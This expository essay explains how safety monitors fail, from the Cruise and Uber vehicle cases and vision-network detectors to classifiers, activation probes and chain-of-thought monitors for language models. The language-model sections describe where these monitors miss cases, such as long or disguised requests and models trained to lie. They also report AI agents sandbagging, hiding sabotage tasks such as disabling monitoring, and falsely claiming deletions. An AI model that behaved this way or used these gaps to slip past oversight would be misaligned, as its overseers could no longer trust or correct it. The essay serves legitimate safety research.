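A boiler control can shut the gas valve without diagnosing the fault, because a closed valve is safe in every case. A car on a public road has no action that is always safe. After a minor knock in heavy traffic, standing still invites another collision, so pulling over is usually safer. With a person under the car, any movement is dangerous. The car must therefore determine what has happened just after a collision, when an unusual situation is most likely to cause sensor errors. An Arizona order that the NTSB cites in its Tempe report defines a driverless car's "minimal risk condition" as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car reaches when its driving system fails. The Cruise car had already stopped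 completely, and it caused the dragging injuries by moving again.

Designers who can't rely on the diagnosis can choose the response whose worst outcome is least bad. A car that stands still after every collision will sometimes block traffic, and another vehicle may hit it, but a car that moves off may kill somebody underneath it. The car could, for example, stay where it is until its sensors positively confirm that nobody is nearby or a remote operator has checked.

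The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to an NHTSA document. It described the defect as the car attempting to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because, the state said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident.

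The evidence for this case is less independent than for the others. Cruise hired both Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the company's dealings with regulators and the media. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In detailed notes on the report, Luu records that the lawyers interviewed no regulators or public officials and left the general safety of Cruise's cars to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but the public version of its analysis is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes in a study based on both documents. Exponent's account of the car's errors is more credible because it is detailed and unflattering to Cruise, but outsiders can't check it against the full data.

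### Accidents without a denominator

One accident is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. Accidents have shown that a test can disable the device it tests, and that a fail-safe circuit can report an occupied track as empty. A designer can look for the same mechanism in a new system, including one that monitors AI, without knowing how common that mechanism is.

Accidents are a much poorer guide to how often such a failure occurs. Investigators study a monitor because it failed when somebody needed it, so their cases are not a fair sample of monitors. Counting accidents doesn't work either, because a monitor can be faulty for years without causing one, as at Rosslyn. The rate of about 5.5% (82 faulty circuits out of 1,482) came from testing equipment across the network after the accident. It is the rate of one weakness in one manufacturer's equipment on one metro system, so it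 is little help in estimating how often trains collide.

What would have prevented an accident is less certain than what happened. The records show that Uber's system suppressed braking for a second, but they can't show how often the same delay had prevented a needless emergency stop, or how many crashes those stops would have caused. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the one alarm that mattered from 8,000, but a controller had to judge them without knowing the outcome.

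Monitors also leave much less evidence when they work than when they fail. A boiler that shuts down after losing its flame may lead to a service call, and a train that stops behind another leaves no evidence. A monitor that misses one of 1,000 dangerous situations leads to one accident report, and so does a monitor that misses one of two.

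## Experiments with monitors for image recognition

Unlike accident records, experiments can measure how often a monitor misses a dangerous case. Many such experiments test monitors for neural networks that recognise objects in images.

### Why there is usually nothing to compare with

A flame detector relies on a current that almost nothing but a flame can produce, but no comparable reading exists for whether a picture contains a pedestrian. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional monitor can check a system against a second source of observation, but complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A second network could check the first, but both may fail on the same hard images. A laser scanner can confirm that something is in the way, but not what a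 road sign says. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct labels are often unavailable in operation, so monitors use changes in the data as a proxy for accuracy.

Landing an aircraft is a partial exception, because the dimensions of the runway are known. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate a runway's four corners in a camera image. The corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns, so the coordinates have to be consistent with one another. The monitor finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners and calculates where the corners should appear. It raises an alarm if the discrepancy between the calculated corners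 and the network's corners is too large for the network's predicted uncertainty. When the researchers simulated an error of 184 metres in the location of the runway's far end, the discrepancies were clearly larger than normal. However, the monitor can't detect an error if all four corners are wrong in a way that fits another aircraft position.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far off an aircraft's estimated position could be if a fault went undetected. If this bound exceeds the permitted error, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. The calculation needs an assumption about which corners can be wrong together, because an unrestricted fault could shift the position by any distance without causing a discrepancy.

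A pedestrian has no surveyed corners, so most monitors for vision have to observe something other than whether the answer is right.

### Operating conditions, familiarity and likely errors

Operating-domain monitoring checks whether the system is working under the conditions its designers specified (the operational design domain). Out-of-distribution monitoring checks whether the input resembles the network's training data. Out-of-model-scope monitoring tries to determine whether a given network is wrong about a given input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, so two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes.

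Suppose a landing system is designed for use only in clear daylight. Fog is then outside its operating domain. A runway in a red desert on a clear day is inside the domain, but it is out of distribution if every training image showed green countryside. The network may still find that runway easily. It may also miss a runway like those in the training images in clear daylight, and only an out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to raise an alarm in that case.

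Guérin and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, and argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they stop. This is easy in an experiment because every image has a correct label. Labels aren't available in service, so even an out-of-model-scope monitor must infer errors from signs such as low confidence.

### Two common scores

An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and combines these into one raw score for each class. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

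probability of a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and the monitor flags an image if this probability is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features *μ* of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For an image with features *f*, the squared distance to a class is:

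*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

The monitor uses *D*² for the nearest class and flags the image if it is too high. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them.

As an invented example, suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two features. Cats average 0 on both features, while dogs average 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Only the first feature helps separate the classes, so the second doesn't affect the raw scores. The raw score for "cat" is 8 minus four times the first feature, and the raw score for "dog" is always 0.

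A typical cat has features 0.5 and 0.25. Its raw score for "cat" is 6, which gives a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 0.998. Its squared distance from the average cat is (0.5/1)² + (0.25/0.5)² = 0.5. Suppose the monitors flag probabilities below 0.9 and squared distances above 9. If the features are normally distributed, about 1% of familiar images exceed the distance threshold.

| Image | Features | Maximum softmax probability | Squared distance to nearest class |
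|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Cat that looks like a dog | 1.9, 0 | 0.60 (flagged) | 3.6 |
| Aeroplane | 0, 3 | 0.9997 | 36 (flagged) |
| Dog that the network labels "cat" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.998 | 1.25 |

The aeroplane gets a higher probability of being a cat than the typical cat does, because the aeroplane is unusual only in the feature that the raw scores ignore. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of every score calculated from the raw scores alone. The mislabelled dog passes both monitors because it has the features of an ordinary cat.

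Real networks produce similar cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The probabilities are still useful for ranking images. If one picks a correctly read digit and a misread one at random, the network assigns the higher probability to the correctly read one 97% of the time. Researchers call this figure the AUROC, and random guessing would give 50%. For a network that sorts images into 100 classes, the AUROC was 87%.

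The distance score fails when training has not required the network to learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 53.7%.

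### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested whether success at detecting unfamiliar images is a good indicator of safety. They trained monitors on each of three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers. For each collection, they assembled nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things the network had not been trained to recognize, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained small alterations designed to make the network fail. They used two types of network, which made 54 test scenarios in total.

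The experiments first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was possible because the images were already labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. The detector rejected all the unfamiliar images and accepted all the familiar ones. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it stopped less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images. It did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

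In one of their examples, a network correctly classified 93.7% of its original test images, but only 55.2% after the researchers tripled the brightness. Among 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all the bright ones, which would stop 448 of the 511 errors but also discard 552 correct answers. The detector would score 100% on a test of how well it recognizes unfamiliar images, even though it would miss one error in eight.

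It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. With the brightness doubled instead of tripled, the same network still recognized 80.4% of the images correctly. Somebody has to decide whether such images count as unfamiliar, and the monitor's test result depends on that decision.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including the two scores described above, on both tasks, and the rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box encloses the training images' features in the smallest boxes that contain them and flags any image whose features fall outside. It stopped a clearly larger share of the networks' errors than the other monitors did, but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual unfamiliarity benchmarks could therefore have chosen a monitor that let more errors through.

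For the five monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. Finding it requires labelled examples, so the comparison shows what each monitor could achieve with a well-chosen threshold. Other experiments on image monitors test ways to choose one in advance. The researchers also made a simple improvement to Outside-the-Box by fitting it only to training images that the network had classified correctly. This raised the share of errors it stopped from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were justified.

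Real detectors also often fail to recognise unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors that used scores based on the network's outputs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did better, but even the largest network's features could not fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that softmax probabilities measure uncertainty about the label, which can be high for a familiar picture that shows two objects. This is a defect when detecting unfamiliar images, but it may help in detecting errors, because the network is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous picture.

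### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They used synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the training images met their own specification of a normal approach, so they discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

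The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within set limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. It did not use the image. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four simple properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flagged values that were extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor read values from the end of the network and flagged any outside the boxes drawn around values from correct detections. Under this classification, the Mahalanobis distance also counts as out-of-model-scope monitoring, because it uses the network's internal features.

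A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. Dario and colleagues then measured three shares of all images. The safety gain is the share the network got wrong and the monitor rejected, the residual hazard is the share the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, and the availability cost is the share the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the network's error rate on the images the monitor accepted.

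| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and out of model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

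Together the monitors stopped 48% of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement one another. The monitors did mostly stop different errors, but their overlap is roughly what chance would produce, since alarms raised independently would have stopped about 51%.

The error rates on accepted images, in the last column, are less encouraging. Rejecting images at random also reduces the residual hazard, because the system then gives fewer answers, but it leaves the error rate on accepted images at 20.2%. The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors barely improved on that rate. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. On these images, adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two did not lower the error rate. The operating-domain monitor, however, is meant to enforce a specification.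 An aircraft outside the specified approach should not be using the system, even if the network happens to find the runway.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-domain monitor could not detect these changes. The next table uses their figures to compare the other two monitors under four of the 15 conditions.

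| Condition | Network's error rate | Out of distribution: errors stopped | Out of distribution: false alarm rate | Out of model scope: errors stopped | Out of model scope: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

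The out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every image with noise or defocus blur. A pilot would want this when the noise is heavy. With light noise, however, the network was still right on about two thirds of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. The monitor mostly missed medium frosted blur, which almost doubled the network's error rate.

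The out-of-model-scope monitor did badly under all four conditions. With heavy noise, it flagged correct answers far more often than wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks the internal values behind each runway the network detects. If the network detects no runway, the monitor has nothing to check, so it cannot flag a missed runway, the most serious kind of error.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) describes a newer monitor, which detects when the image given to a landing network has no runway in it. The researchers broke the network's internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns. The monitor checks for 34 of these, most of which respond to features such as runway edges and markings rather than to the style of the image. It distinguished pictures with a runway from pictures without one with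 an AUROC of 96%. The researchers made the pictures without a runway by cropping the runway's corners out of the frame, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor can detect when the network gets the position of a visible runway wrong.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues show that unfamiliarity is a poor measure of a monitor's success, but it can still be a good thing to monitor. Developers can build such a monitor without examples of the network's errors. Lee and colleagues found that they could tune the Mahalanobis score using training images alone. In the invented example, the threshold of 9 came from the spread of familiar images, without any labelled mistakes. This matters most for a network that rarely fails in testing, because its developers have few errors to learn from.

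Labelled errors also come only from conditions that somebody thought to test. A monitor that compares images with the training data can react to a dirty lens or a failing sensor that nobody anticipated. Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor had never been fitted to noisy images, yet it rejected almost all of them. This monitor also processes the image before the network does, so a fault inside the network can't disable it. Their out-of-model-scope monitor depends on values from the network, so a common-cause failure could affect both the monitor and the network.

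This kind of warning covers only what the monitor measures, and a truck parked on the runway hardly changes an image's brightness or saturation. Making the network itself more sensitive to unfamiliar images can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%. For mild changes such as a little blur, they would often prefer the network to classify the image correctly rather than raise an alarm.

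A developer who uses an unfamiliarity monitor as a precaution can still test how many errors it stops and how many correct answers it discards. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in such tests.

### From benchmark to runway

A monitor's results depend on the mix of images in the benchmark. Rejecting every slightly noisy image does little harm if noise affects one landing in 10,000, but a lot if the camera is always a little noisy. Results also depend on which images the experimenters count as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that the features best suited to detecting one set of unfamiliar images made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting others. Results may not carry over to a different network either. In the benchmarks reported in *CORE*, feature-based scores varied more between two common types of network than any other kind of score did.

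Dario and colleagues had trained the network only on synthetic images, so they left out the real footage in their dataset. They also had no weather records, so their operating-domain monitor could not check for the clear daylight that their specification required. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

The experiment scored each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft's camera records the same runway repeatedly. The three monitors together missed 52% of errors. The chance of missing ten errors in a row would be about 1 in 700 if the misses were independent, but could be as high as 52% if something about the runway caused them. Only tests on whole landing approaches could show which figure is closer.

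The safety gain also counts a danger as averted whenever a monitor rejects a wrong answer, however late the alarm comes. A pilot who loses the camera's guidance three nautical miles from the runway has time to switch to other instruments or abandon the approach, but a pilot who loses it at 0.08 nautical miles, about 150 metres, has only a couple of seconds to react.

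## Experiments with monitors for language models

A monitor for a language model can also raise its alarm too late. Suppose the retailer's email agent is about to send a customer's address to a stranger. The first signs are in the model's internal computations. Others may follow in its written reasoning, the text of the reply, the command to send it and then the mail server's delivery record, and a monitor can read any of these. The delivery record is the best evidence of a disclosure, but a monitor that relies on it raises its alarm only after the stranger has the address.

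### Five signals, ordered by distance from the harm

| Signal | What it measures directly | What it is a proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the world | Changed files, network connections, messages delivered to an unapproved address | Intent, and harm that appears later or elsewhere |
| Tool calls | Requests for a forbidden action | What the action will actually change |
| Output text | Dangerous instructions or private details in a reply | What the agent has done |
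| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons that the model wrote down | The model's real reasons, and what it will do next |
| Activations | Only the model's internal numbers | Everything above, through patterns learned from examples |

Operating systems, networks and databases record effects, and an ordinary program can check those records against a rule. If the rule concerns only who received what, the program doesn't need to understand language. However, the check can come too late unless the system can delay the effect, as the retailer's mail queue does, or reverse it.

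An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands such as "send this text to this address". The software that carries them out can pause each call until a monitor approves it. A fixed rule can catch a forbidden address, and a language model can judge less obvious cases. But a call is only a proxy for its effect. For example, a command to run a clean-up program doesn't show which files the program will delete.

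Developers usually monitor output text with a classifier trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. This works best when the text itself is harmful. Text is weak evidence of anything beyond the text itself. For example, some agents reported deleting material that they had not deleted.

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent is trying to get round a restriction. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use language models as monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The reasoning often comes before the action, so the monitor can give a warning before the agent acts, but it can detect only what the agent has written down.

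Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

Here the *x*'s are activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. But developers can't tell from the probe's weights which feature of the examples it has learned, and it may not be the one they intended.

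This order reflects how directly each monitor measures the safety property, not how accurate the monitor is. A good monitor of an indirect signal can outperform a poor monitor of a more direct one.

### Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous replies

If a model must not give detailed help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the reply itself contains the violation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic monitors for such violations. Its older system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The newer classifiers judge the reply together with the request, because a reply can be hard to interpret without the question it answers. They do this while the model is still writing, so they can cut the reply off.

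Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a linear probe. The probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only lead to a second check. For one model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

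Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout that text. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the harmless beginning had little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop a reply. The two changes together worked better than either alone.

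The table compares the four systems they tested. A "serious gap" is a single approach that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious gaps found | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: request and reply judged separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
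| One classifier for request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system flagged 0.050% of all queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous, so this figure is not a false alarm rate. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

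The evidence on missed detections is weaker. The last system has the lowest rate of serious gaps per attempt, but testers found one gap in 198,000 attempts, when they would have expected only 1.7 at the third system's rate. That difference is no evidence of an improvement. Even at the older system's rate, there was about a one in nine chance of finding no more than one. The questions and the guarded models also changed between some rounds. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic cut the cost by more than 96% with no sign of weaker protection.

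The number of gaps found per attempt depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so it also isn't a missed detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring that rate by using a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against a probe alone. This nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores and the classifier's were less closely correlated. The lower correlation gives some protection against common-cause failure, though both had learned from the same kind of training data.

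### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations that the user's request produces, before the model replies. This is difficult because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Long requests were a major problem. A request can contain a million tokens of computer code, of which only 20 reveal an attack. Suppose a probe gives those 20 tokens a score of 5 and all the others −1, and flags a request if its overall score is above 0. The average over the whole request is almost exactly −1, so the attack passes. Using the highest token score instead would catch the attack, but among a million harmless tokens there is a good chance that at least one scores high by accident. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues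 averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average.

The table gives their results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to judge each request.

| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary short requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | False alarms: very long requests | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in very long requests | Missed: attacks in longer conversations |
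|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Probe using the overall average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Probe using windows (the one they chose) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Its overall error, a weighted average across all the test sets, was 2.6%, slightly worse than the 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both figures are low partly because a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe missed over a quarter of the attacks in longer conversations and 42% of a set of deliberately disguised requests. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests for which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower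 overall error than either monitor alone, but the margins of uncertainty are wide.

The probe that averaged over the whole request looked adequate on short attacks but missed nearly every long one, so a single accuracy figure would be a poor measure of its performance.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect from text than a request for help with a cyberattack, because a lie and an honest statement can use the same words. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published linear probes to detect deception. It trained them on activations from contrasting pairs of prompts and reported that they detected at least 96% of deceptive cases with a false alarm rate of 1%.

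Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the missed detection rate rose from at most 4% to about 27%, although the probe had not changed.

They then tested whether such methods work on models trained to lie, rather than prompted to. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One, for example, did worse on maths questions in English than in other languages. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies from the trained models.

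Other tests also gave uneven results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team gave models hidden behaviours and another tried to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Probes similar to Apollo's gave clearly higher scores on one sandbagging model, but on another the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it was not. The first team also caused false alarms that the second found difficult to correct.

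*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 97.9%, so it nearly always ranked a falsified case above a neutral one. But the probe detected 56.8% of the falsified cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

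### The labelling problem

All these figures assume that the test cases have correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai (who had also worked on Apollo's probes) and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve something. To label a case, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

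A model that gives wrong answers whenever a certain name appears may be following a learned habit rather than trying to mislead anyone. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party is likely to believe.

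Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is lying. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was cast as a trading bot that acted on an illegal tip, and its boss then asked whether it had inside information. The model may have been lying to the boss, or playing a character who lies. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard hiding a security breach from the US president, and described its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, as a novelist might.

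A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake.

Wrong labels can make a poor detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test contains 100 cases labelled as deception, but 40 of them are role-play that misleads nobody. A perfect detector of deception would flag only the other 60 and appear to miss 40%. A detector that reacted to any false statement would flag all 100 and appear perfect.

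Researchers have tried to get round the problem by taking labels from the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues checked that their 13 models had written down the hidden belief there before denying it. This makes the labels more credible but leaves out any deception that a model doesn't write down. It also favours monitors that read the chain of thought, and one of these scored best, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge some circularity, because proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection.

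In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose a simpler target than deception, namely statements that the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain such a statement. Most labels depend only on the text, for example when an assistant contradicts the result of a search it just ran. Probes trained on these transcripts did well on several models with hidden goals, most of them from the work by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of eight such models. These results are much more encouraging than the earlier ones, although a simple measure of how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie did about as well overall.

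On one of the eight models, the maths underperformer, the AUROC was only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. As evidence, they show that the AUROC rose to 93% once the model was given an example of its own behaviour. They may be right, but their explanation also shows how hard it is to count a deception detector's mistakes.

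### Labels for narrower properties

The labelling problem is much smaller for behaviour, because we can establish that an agent opened a file without permission even if we don't know what it believes. Cooney and colleagues argue similarly for a modest use of lie detectors. They say that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, so a detector can be useful even if it reacts to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies specifically.

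OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI gave agents an ordinary coding task together with a secret one, such as disabling monitoring. The agents worked on isolated copies of the company's services. A program then inspected the state of those copies and labeled whether the sabotage had succeeded. Because the labels were based on the agents' actual effects on the services, the experimenters could use them to test monitors that rely on less direct signals.

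Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents with secret tasks. A language model labelled each step as serving either the main task or the secret one. After every tool call, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They compared the probe's score for the answer "no" with its score for "yes". The table gives the highest AUROC for each type of monitor on two collections of tasks.

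| Tasks | Best probe | Best monitor reading only the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The differences were larger at a false alarm rate of 1%. On one of the three agents, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the action monitor did, so the most distant signal gave the better monitor in this experiment. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, so detection might be lower in use. They also couldn't fairly test the strongest commercial models as monitors, because the providers blocked many of the requests.

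Behavioural labels can still be disputed. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents were supposed to ask before taking certain actions, and the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operations required permission. A clearer rule can settle this kind of disagreement, but not one about what a model believes.

There are also reasons to keep monitoring intent. Cooney and colleagues point out that one dangerous action might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, while evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would suggest that it would try again. Some misconduct also looks the same as innocent behaviour. For example, a model that deliberately fails a test of its abilities gives the same wrong answers as a model that doesn't know the right ones.

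### Measuring how much the chain of thought reveals

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for measuring "monitorability", which is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from a signal such as its chain of thought. Monitorability doesn't require the chain of thought to be a complete record of the model's computation. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers need not write that 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can compute that itself.

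OpenAI uses three kinds of tests. In the first, the experimenters change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. The third kind concerns a property that a grader can check separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

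The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is a product, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out:

g-mean² = (1 − missed detection rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. The earlier mail monitor, with a missed detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%, would score 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.69. A monitor with those two rates reversed would get the same score, but it would raise 300 false alarms on 1,000 safe messages instead of 20. The score is suitable for comparing models, but not for deciding whether a monitor is usable.

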